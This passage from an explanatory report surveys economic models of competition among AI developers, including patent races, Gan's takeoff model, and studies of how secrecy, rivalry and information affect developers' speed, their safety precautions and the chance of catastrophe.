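If developers make a single payment, each rival after the first makes every developer try less hard, because its money buys a smaller chance of winning. If they pay yearly costs instead, a rival also benefits them by bringing the race to an end sooner, when everyone stops paying. In both versions, the breakthrough comes earlier when there are more developers.

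AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre is mostly an upfront payment, while salaries, electricity and rented chips are running costs. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, combined both in one model and could not say in general whether more rivals raise or lower each firm's effort. He also objected that these models do not really describe races, because a firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on its current spending, so no firm can be ahead.

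### Leaders, followers and dropouts

A race can have a leader if winning takes two breakthroughs instead of one. Suppose the prize of 100 goes to the first developer to make two breakthroughs in succession, with the same yearly costs and discount rate as in the example. Solving backwards from the last step gives these hazards.

| Position | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Level, two breakthroughs to go | 0.17 | 0.17 |
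| One developer a breakthrough ahead | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Level, one breakthrough to go | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The leader works more than twice as hard as the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. On average, the next breakthrough by either developer takes 2.6 years when one is ahead and 1.4 years when they are level on the last step. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern of effort in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, which models a two-stage race between two firms.

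The follower's position in this example is worth only 4, and the leader's is worth 47. If the follower had to spend 5 on a new data centre to stay in the race, it would drop out, and the leader would ease off to 0.23, the same as a developer without rivals. When luck plays no part, a follower can give up much sooner. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) showed that the winner of such a race often behaves exactly as if it were alone. If competition changes the winner's behaviour at all, it does so only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how much each values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

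The same two economists added chance back into the race in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader again makes the greater effort, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie found that average effort was highest when players were tied.

A forecaster who accepts this theory should consider the gap between the top developers as well as their number. Two companies a few weeks apart would push each other harder than five companies spread over several years. The theory assumes that developers can see the gap, but real developers often cannot.

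### From a research share to a date

Patent-race models have one prize and a few steps, so they say little about the pace of AI in particular. Gan applies the same logic to the takeoff period. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at its end, and it grows according to

growth of F per month = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the developer's installed compute, x is its research share, and the exponent ε is one half. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI helps more with research. Progress therefore speeds up so much that a developer that takes 18 months in total spends about 15 of them reaching the halfway mark.

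Adding up this growth from 0 to 1 gives the arrival date T for any constant research share:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Here x₀ and T₀ are the reference case, a 50% research share and 18 months. The growth rate γ describes research capacity, (xK)^ε, which doubles once a year. With Gan's numbers the formula becomes

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

For a research share of 0.06% under the common rule, √(0.5/0.0006) is about 29. The right-hand side is then about 54, or 2^5.75, so T is 5.75 years. That is 69 months, 51 months longer than the 18-month pace. At the other extreme, a developer that puts 95% of its compute into research and 5% into safety needs 14.6 months, only 3.4 months less than the 18-month pace.

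### The prize and the hurdle

In Gan's model, the developers compete for commercial leadership. A developer's chance of winning it is

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers),

where κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan uses 0.075 a month. A lead of one year then multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery that ignores speed. With a very large κ, whoever arrives first almost certainly wins.

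A developer that survives the takeoff period has a company worth B, plus a prize Π if it wins. It loses everything if any developer causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Going slower lowers the hazard by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability, but raises it by adding months spent with dangerous systems. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay, and writes a reduction of 0.01 as 1% a month.

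Consider one of three level developers deciding whether to arrive a month later. Discounting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff. Its chance of the prize falls by 1.7 percentage points, and because the prize is worth three times as much as the company, that costs another 2.5%. The total cost is 2.75%. The delay makes only its own AI safer, though, and that AI accounts for a third of the total hazard. The value of a month therefore has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the developer accepts the delay. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle, and for any number of developers it is

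Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), which is one half here. The formula separates the reasons for hurrying:

| Reason to hurry | Term | Size, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25% |
| Ignoring the hazard that falls on rivals | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Better odds of the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
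| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | about 8.3% |

Under a common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by only 0.25%. All the developers' arrival dates move together, so nobody's odds of arriving first change, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard. Racing developers require a reduction of 8.3%, which is 33 times as large. Even that is not outlandish, since if all three arrived a month later than in the 18-month race, an 8.3% reduction would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

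### What Gan put in and what came out

These are the main results of the model.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
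| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three racing, contest twice as sensitive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The figures in the top row are inputs to the model, not findings. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project, as does the 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, which Gan uses to work out how productive safety research is. Gan assumed the growth of compute, the square root, the discount rate and the size of the prize, and fitted κ to the 50% research share. The other rows are the model's results, given those inputs.

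The 7.5% in the hurdle is therefore a remainder. With a 50% research share, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the ignored hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, so κ has to be large enough to supply the rest. Anything else that makes real developers hurry, such as fear of a foreign rival or investors' impatience, would be included in the same term. Gan also leaves out revenue from serving customers, so in the model a developer earns nothing from compute it moves out of research. Developers who need that revenue have a reason to do less research than the model suggests.

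Gan repeated the calculation for full-speed takeoff periods of 9 to 36 months. Below about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. With κ held at 0.075, developers who could finish in 9 months at a 50% share choose a 95% share and finish in 7, while those who would need 36 months choose a 33% share and take 39. Rivalry therefore shortens a short takeoff and slightly lengthens a long one. In a short takeoff, the danger is concentrated in fewer months, so each month spent at a dangerous level adds more risk and delay is less valuable. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 63 to 84 months in all these cases, so its length depends much less on the assumed speed of the technology than it does in the race.

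### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. To measure how much of that gap comes from the contest, Gan makes the prize independent of speed while each developer still counts only its own share of the hazard. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap.

But the contest's share of the gap depends on whether it is removed first or second. If each developer first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, research falls to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The contest and the ignored hazard reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three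 times as much weight to every gain from speed. The 91% figure therefore includes an effect that the two produce together.

The two orders give closer results for the speed of the race. The arrival formula gives 37 months when developers count the full hazard but still compete. Removing the contest therefore adds 37 months if done first (from 18 to 55) and 32 months if done second (from 37 to 69), which is 72% or 63% of the 51-month difference. On Gan's assumptions, competition for the prize accounts for about two thirds of the difference in speed.

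This conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. When Gan fitted the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for racing developers fell to 1.7% a month, and the common rule allowed a research share of 0.72%, which gives a takeoff period of 48 months. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap in risk if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%.

If the danger is below about 11.8%, the model can explain the race without a contest. At 10%, the value of a month is 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that comes from discounting and ignored hazard alone, so developers would do more than 50% research even if the prize were awarded by lottery. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. Those figures are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but a developer that believed them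 would go fast even without a rival. Two people who agree on everything in Gan's model except the danger can therefore disagree about whether ending the competition would change much.

In the model, little changes when one competitor stops almost all its research. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, they still finish in 20 months, two months later than before, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. For a similar reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on research, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

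### More developers, or more ways to split the compute

In Gan's main results, adding a third developer shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 18, and adding a fourth shortens it to 14.6. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With each added developer, the others have one more rival to take the prize from, and each counts a smaller share of the danger as its own.

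The second reason is Gan's modelling assumption that the total hazard stays fixed when developers are added, so each is responsible for a smaller part. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. The fourth developer then makes the others slow down slightly, because the prize is worth less relative to everything else at stake. The total risk still rises because more developers can cause a catastrophe.

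In both versions, each developer has its own compute, and a newcomer takes none from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also considers dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm splits its part between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so both total speed and the danger rise.

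Suppose the industry has 90 units of compute, and that one developer alone would spend 40% of it on speed, while three competitors would each spend 60% of their share.

| Case | Compute for speed, each | Compute for speed, total |
|---|---|---|
| One developer with 90 units | 36 | 36 |
| Three developers sharing 90 units | 18 | 54 |
| Three developers with 90 units each | 54 | 162 |

When each competitor brings its own compute, as in Gan's model, competition speeds up the frontier whether one counts total work or work per developer. When they share a fixed pool of compute, three developers are faster than one if they make independent attempts at the same breakthrough, because their work adds up. They are slower than one if each has to repeat the same training runs and experiments to reach the frontier, because then only the work per developer matters.

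Gan's capability equation multiplies compute by the research share, so dividing the compute equally among three developers slows each one as much as cutting its research share to a third. If their work overlaps completely, competition has to more than triple the research share before it speeds up the frontier. It easily does in Gan's model, where a single developer would do almost no research. A real monopolist with investors and customers would probably do much more, and then dividing the compute could slow the frontier more than rivalry speeds it up.

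The work of rival AI developers must fall somewhere between complete overlap and complete independence, because they run many of the same experiments in secret but also try different approaches. In the example with one breakthrough, two independent developers with a hazard of 0.36 a year each have an expected wait of 1.4 years. If their attempts always succeeded or failed together, the wait would be 2.8 years. Vickers found that stronger links between competitors' attempts reduce the number of active competitors, and raise research effort under some conditions but not others. Loury found that firms in a race spend more than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores that its own success makes the others' spending worthless.

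The number of companies may also matter less than the number of projects. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models firms that can each run several projects aimed at the same innovation. If the firms compete on price, the total amount of research does not depend on how many firms there are. A large AI developer can run several projects at once, but its compute limits how many, so the result may apply only partly to AI.

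Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI. The effect on danger depends on how many firms are competing. Up to a critical number, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI, but beyond it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Co-author Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

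A fixed supply of chips also weakens the effect of rivalry, because developers who all want more compute bid up its price. *The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous draft, models two developers whose training competes for compute with households' ordinary use of AI. In this model, if training grows from half of all compute to three quarters, the price of compute doubles, so the developers spend three times as much on training for only 50% more compute. Under the square-root relationship in Gan's model, that increase would make research 22% faster. The draft is theoretical and uses no data, but it is right that AI spending can grow faster than effort when supply is tight.

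### When developers can copy each other

A rival speeds a developer up only if losing to it would be worse than having no rival. In the example with one breakthrough, the loser got nothing and the equilibrium hazard was 0.36. If the loser can instead copy the winner and earn 50, the hazard falls to 0.24, just above the 0.23 that a developer would choose with no rival. If the loser earns 80, the hazard is 0.18, so a rival slows each developer down. The turning point is a loser's payoff of 54, the value of being alone in the race.

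Gan considers the extreme case of copying, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All developers then work from the same frontier, so moving faster does not help any of them win the prize. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry's frontier and raises the danger to everyone, so each must take into account all the hazard it adds. This removes both reasons for racing, and research falls to 0.06%, the same level as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce a rule.

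The result depends on how the developers' contributions combine. Gan treats the shared frontier as moving with the developers' average research, so three developers who publish go no faster than one developer doing the same share of research. In reality, sharing would let them divide the work. If their contributions added up in full, three developers who each kept doing 50% research would get through the takeoff period in 12.5 months instead of 18. Open publication therefore makes research more productive but less rewarding, and it slows AI down only if developers respond by doing much less research.

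Gan lists several ways actual publication falls short of the ideal. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start for the length of the delay, and in this model even a three-month head start multiplies its odds of winning the prize by 1.25. Developers can also hold back their best findings. Foreign rivals can use whatever is published without publishing anything themselves, which could restart the race at a higher speed. Open publication seems likely to shrink the leads that developers race for, but it would slow them to the pace of a common rule only if all of Gan's conditions hold.

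### Earlier releases and faster research

Rivalry can also make AI appear to advance faster by changing when developers release their models. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, assumes that a model improves with development time at a rate competition cannot change. Developers choose only when to release it, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market.

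Suppose a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), developers discount the future by 10% a year, and releasing first brings 60% of the market. A developer alone releases its model after 29 months, at 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the developer compares 60% of the market now with 40% later, and going first becomes the better choice after less than nine months, when quality has reached 51%. Qi concludes that both developers release at that point. Under the paper's payoffs, however, a developer whose rival has just released would do better to wait and bring out a better model, so the payoffs imply an early date only for the first release.

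In this model, research goes at the same speed with or without a rival. Outsiders would still see capable models sooner, because competition shortens the deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability and others being able to observe it. If the lag falls from six months to two, public models move four months ahead of their old trend. Afterwards they advance at the old pace, unless the lag keeps shrinking. Someone who fitted a trend line to release dates during that change would overestimate the speed of research.

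## What changes when developers do not know how far ahead their rivals are?

The deployment lag hides a developer's progress from its rivals as well as from forecasters. In the race with two breakthroughs, each developer's effort depended heavily on whether it was ahead, behind or level. A developer that cannot see its rival's position has to guess which it is.

### Estimating what a rival has not released

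An outsider can roughly estimate a hidden lead from the speed of the frontier and the age of a rival's models when it releases them. Suppose that the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, that the rival keeps up with it, and that the rival's deployment lag is three to six months. Its internal model is then ahead of its public one by between

15 × 3/12 ≈ 4 points and 15 × 6/12 ≈ 8 points.

That range is wide enough that a developer may not be able to tell who is leading. Suppose a developer has an internal model at 165 and its rival's best public model is at 159. If the rival's public models lag its internal ones by three months, its internal model is at about 163 and the developer is ahead. If the lag is six months, the rival's internal model is at 166.5 and the developer is behind.

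The hidden lead also grows between releases. If a rival releases a model every four months and each is three months old at release, its public model is seven months old just before the next one comes out. Over those four months, its hidden lead grows from about 4 points to about 9, so outsiders underestimate the lead most just before a release.

Converting months into points adds more uncertainty. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. That is 2 points a month, compared with 1.25 at a rate of 15 points a year. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI gave three months and 7 points. The frontier rises in jumps, so a model that would have matched the best one a few months ago can be far below the current best. At 2 points a month, a lag of three to six months hides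 6 to 12 points, so the range of 4 to 8 is probably too narrow.

### Effort when progress is secret

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modifies Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race so that each firm can keep its first breakthrough secret. Each firm then knows its own position but has to infer its rival's from the fact that nobody has won yet.

Suppose a rival makes the first breakthrough with a hazard of 0.2 a year and the second with a hazard of 0.4. If nobody has won yet, the probability that the rival has made the first breakthrough is 15% after one year and 39% after five. It rises because the rival has had more time, but it never exceeds 50% because a rival that made its first breakthrough long ago would probably have won by now.

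In Kocourek's model, firms also adjust their effort as these beliefs change. A firm still working on its first breakthrough becomes more pessimistic and gradually slows down. It speeds up when it makes the breakthrough, and keeps speeding up as its rival becomes more likely to be level with it. The race can therefore speed up or slow down even when outsiders see no news.

A firm with a secret breakthrough could announce it to discourage its rival, but this could speed the rival up if it has already made its own. In the earlier example, where developers can see each other's progress, one developer's first breakthrough lowers its rival's hazard from 0.17 to 0.12 if the rival has yet to make one, and raises it from 0.26 to 0.36 if the rival already has. Kocourek finds that firms announce a breakthrough immediately only when research is so hard that the rival probably hasn't made one yet. When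 research is easy, firms keep their breakthroughs secret. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather the other announced first.

Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove its success without revealing how it succeeded. An AI developer could publish the benchmark scores of an unreleased model, but rivals might not believe them. If they did, they would also learn that such a model is possible.

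Secrecy can keep a follower in the race. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) models a follower that needs two breakthroughs and a leader that needs only one but tends to put off work. If the follower's first breakthrough stays secret, the follower keeps going at least as long as it would if the contest organiser announced the breakthrough.

### How information affects safety

Armstrong and colleagues also used their model to ask how much safety the teams sacrifice when they know more about each other. The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and a level of precautions s, from 0 to 1. As before, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI avoids a disaster with probability s.

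Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks, since a team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, both teams choose the same s if neither knows any capability, including its own. Cutting s by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, or 0.67d. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the team gains 0.67sd on average. But the team already has a 50% chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut adds d to the chance of disaster, so the cut also lowers its expected payoff by 0.5d. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.67s = 0.5, so s is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. For n teams, the general formula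 is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rival's. In equilibrium it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1),

which is x/2 in this example. Weak teams take few precautions because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Stronger teams use half their advantage to be safer, which squeezes all the scores into half the range. A small cut in precautions is therefore twice as likely to move a team past its rival as it was without any information. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1, so its precautions average 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. For any μ below en − e + 1, the chance is

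1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its precautions at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the follower could match the leader's score only by dropping all its own precautions. It would then win but make disaster certain, which is no better for it than losing. The average lead is 0.5, but in one race in nine the lead is above 1, and the leader cannot use the excess for safety. Precautions therefore average 0.48, and the chance of disaster is 52%.

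The table adds two variations for two teams.

| Enmity and importance of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know nothing, even about their own capability. But AI developers test their own models, so the realistic choice is between secrecy and openness (the last two columns). Openness is slightly safer at lower enmity, but secrecy is much safer when capability matters more. Secrecy is dangerous when both teams are weak, while openness is dangerous when they are close in capability. As capability becomes more important, the chance that both are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

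Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams don't know their rivals' capabilities. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

In this model, precautions lower a team's place in the ranking but take no time. If they did take time, as safety testing does, developers who took fewer precautions would finish sooner. Information that increased the danger would then also make frontier AI advance faster.

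### When the leader might still lose

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states, but the same reasoning works for two companies. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

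Emery-Xu and colleagues solve for perfect Bayesian equilibria. The states choose at the same time, so neither can learn from the other's choice. Under secrecy, each state knows only the range within which its rival's capability falls. Under openness, it knows its rival's exact capability.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, while those close together cut back on safety. The table gives the model's chance of disaster at full enmity when both states know how large the capability lead is.

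| Known lead | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% | 0% |

Two states that know they are level each take precautions of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. They are more careful when luck matters more, because cutting back on safety then raises their chance of winning by less. At full enmity, they take every precaution when m is 2 or less.

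Luck also adds danger by letting the weaker and more reckless state win more often. Under openness, the extra caution outweighs this danger as races become less decisive. States react more slowly under secrecy because the winner is typically well ahead of the loser, so a little luck hardly changes its chances. Weak states that do not know where they stand also continue to take risks. For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below 6 and less dangerous when m is above 6.

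Even in a decisive race, the advantage of secrecy can be tiny. At these settings and with no luck involved, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a 49.5% chance of disaster under both secrecy and openness. Secrecy is clearly better only when the race is decisive and capability differences are large compared with what a team can gain by taking risks.

Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter just as much, each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the example where nobody knows any state's capability, precautions fall from 0.75 to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. This version seems closer to AI development, since a developer in second place may also have dangerous systems.

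Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer how to build a bomb, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test despite physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to higher decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain much of the change.

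Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Gan assumes that a one-year lead gives a developer odds of 2.5 to 1 against a rival, so luck still matters a lot. The race would be more decisive if extra compute reliably produced better models, and less decisive if the next advance depended on an unpredictable discovery. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

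### What a rival's success reveals

Developers of the same technology can learn from each other's results. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a rival's breakthrough is bad news for a firm because the rival is now ahead, but also good news because the project may be easier than the firm thought.

The easy-or-hard example shows how strong the good news can be. If the breakthrough is easy, a rival succeeds within a year with probability 33%, and if it is hard, with probability 9.5%. Starting from even odds, the rival's success therefore raises the probability of "easy" to

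0.33 / (0.33 + 0.095) ≈ 78%.

If the developer worked on the same breakthrough for the whole year and failed, accounting for that failure as well gives a probability of 72%. Without the rival's success, a year of failure would have lowered the probability to 43%.

Now suppose that winning a prize of 100 takes a second breakthrough of the same difficulty, which nobody can start on until the year is over. The developer has to make two breakthroughs before its rival makes one. With equal hazards, it has a one in four chance of winning, worth 25. If taking part costs 6 a year, the rest of the race costs an average of 11 if the breakthroughs are easy and 45 if they are hard. On average, the developer therefore gains 14 by staying in if they are easy and loses 20 if they are hard, so it should stay if the probability of "easy" is above 59%. It stays at 72%, but would have quit at 43%. The rival's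 success has made the developer more willing to continue, even though it is now behind.

The result depends on the cost of taking part. If that cost were almost zero, the developer would stay in the race whatever it believed, and the rival's success would only lower the developer's chance of winning. Choi suggests that such learning may help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. Rivals can learn from an announced success that a project is worth pursuing.

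Developers also learn from failures. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that can vary their effort. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may leave the race. For any given belief, a firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals, but more rivals also provide more evidence. In the easy-or-hard example, a year of failure by two developers lowers the probability of "easy" to 35%, as much as two years of failure by one. Adding developers could therefore speed up research at first but discourage everyone sooner if nobody succeeds.

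### What a rival's exit reveals

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms that each have private evidence about how hard an invention is. A firm can see only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race. The rival's continued presence is encouraging, because a rival with very discouraging evidence would already have left.

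The model works with the gamma prior. In an example with a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years, developer A privately knows of a comparable project that took five years to succeed, and developer B privately knows of one that took eight. The prize is 100 and taking part costs 10 a year, so each developer should stay in the race only while it expects a hazard of at least 0.1 a year.

If A and B pooled their evidence, the shape would be 3 and the rate 23 years, and each year in which both tried and failed would add 2 to the rate. Both would leave after 3.5 years. If they keep their evidence secret, B leaves after 4.3 years. A had planned to stay for up to 6.4 years, but it can work out from B's exit how poor B's evidence was. A's estimate of the hazard drops at once from 0.11 to 0.095, so it leaves too, about ten months later than if it had known B's evidence from the start.

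Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. A firm can also leave early on poor evidence and then regret it when its rival carries on. Secrecy can therefore prolong a race or lead firms to leave it too soon. If firms with very different costs abandon a line of research at almost the same time, that suggests they were relying on each other's presence. Moscarini and Squintani cite the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe all gave up in the early 1990s.

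AI developers might treat each other's spending as evidence that more spending will pay off. Heavy investment by several companies would then be weaker evidence of continued progress than the same number of independent judgements, because each company may be relying partly on the others. A forecaster who counts their decisions as independent would be overconfident in continued growth and might miss how suddenly spending could stop.

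### Overestimating a rival

A developer that overestimates its rival may work too hard. In the example with one breakthrough, a developer that has no rival but believes it has an equal one chooses a hazard of 0.36 a year instead of 0.23. It spends 13 a year instead of 5.3 and expects to succeed in 2.8 years instead of 4.3.

But the same mistake can slow it down. In the race with two breakthroughs, a developer that wrongly believes its rival has already made the first one cuts its hazard from 0.17 to 0.12. If both developers make this mistake, they both slow down.

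The effect on safety can be larger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity, a leader that knows its lead is 1 takes every precaution. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.25, it lowers its precautions to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 75%. The opposite mistake mainly hurts the leader. If its lead is 0.25 but it thinks its lead is 1, it takes every precaution, and a rival that knows this can win with precautions of just under 0.75.

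The "missile gap" is a well-documented case of overestimating a rival. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, dates American fears of a Soviet lead to 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", partly in the hope that the United States would give up the race.

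American intelligence agencies had little evidence against such claims. One joint estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the number of Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961 at 140 to 200. In September 1961, new information led the agencies to cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that was too high, as a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers.

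In September 1961, the head of Air Force intelligence still thought the Soviets probably had about 50 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records one of his reasons, which was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy suggested a substantial missile force. This was weak evidence by Bayes' rule, because a country with few missiles also had reason to act boldly to hide its weakness. The behaviour was perhaps almost as likely with four launchers as with 50.

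Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built up its missiles so fast because it believed it was behind. It had about 40 missiles when it learned in 1961 that it was not behind, and more than 1,000 by 1965. The overestimate of Soviet missiles may have started the build-up, but most of the growth came after it was corrected, so other causes must have sustained the build-up. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and gives more weight to the surge in Soviet missile development and space flight from the summer of 1957.

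The United States sped up when it thought it was behind in missiles, whereas patent-race models predict that a follower eases off, because only the first to finish gets anything. Missiles were useful to the United States whether or not it built them first. Similarly, AI developers can earn money from a good model even if a rival has a better one, so a developer that overestimates its rivals may well speed up too.

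## When would rivals slow down instead of racing on?

Gan's common rule slows the race by setting one level of research for every developer, but someone would have to enforce it. In two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid one.

### Stopping for good

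In *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh allow only a permanent stop, the hazard of disaster, λ, depends on how far the frontier has advanced, and it vanishes once both firms have stopped. Suppose both have reached capability t, and write π for a firm's profit. A firm wants to stop at the first t where the percentage gain in profit from more capability, with its rival standing still, no longer exceeds the hazard:

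∂ ln π / ∂(own capability) ≤ λ(t).

In equilibrium, the frontier never advances beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and, as the only firm still advancing, will want to stop too. Before this point, the firms cannot both plan to stop at the same moment, because either would gain by continuing and taking the lead alone. The frontier also advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress, because in this model a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to continue.

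One of their examples puts numbers on these limits. A firm with capability x and a rival at y earns

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is the value of the market, which grows with the firm's capability at rate β. The second is the firm's share of it, and γ measures how strongly that share depends on being ahead. The hazard is λ₀e^(κt). Take β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. Two level firms each have half the market, so more capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of β + γ/2, or 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 at

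t = ln(0.8/0.2) / 0.4 ≈ 3.5.

A firm whose rival never started has less to gain from advancing, because it soon holds nearly the whole market. Its profits grow at a rate of 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which falls to the hazard rate at about 1.9 units. The frontier therefore stops advancing somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units. The table compares these limits with the point where the firms would stop if they could commit to stopping together. When both advance, neither gains market share, so their profits grow at a rate of only 0.3.

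| Case | Frontier ends at | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that can commit to stopping together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Competing firms, lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
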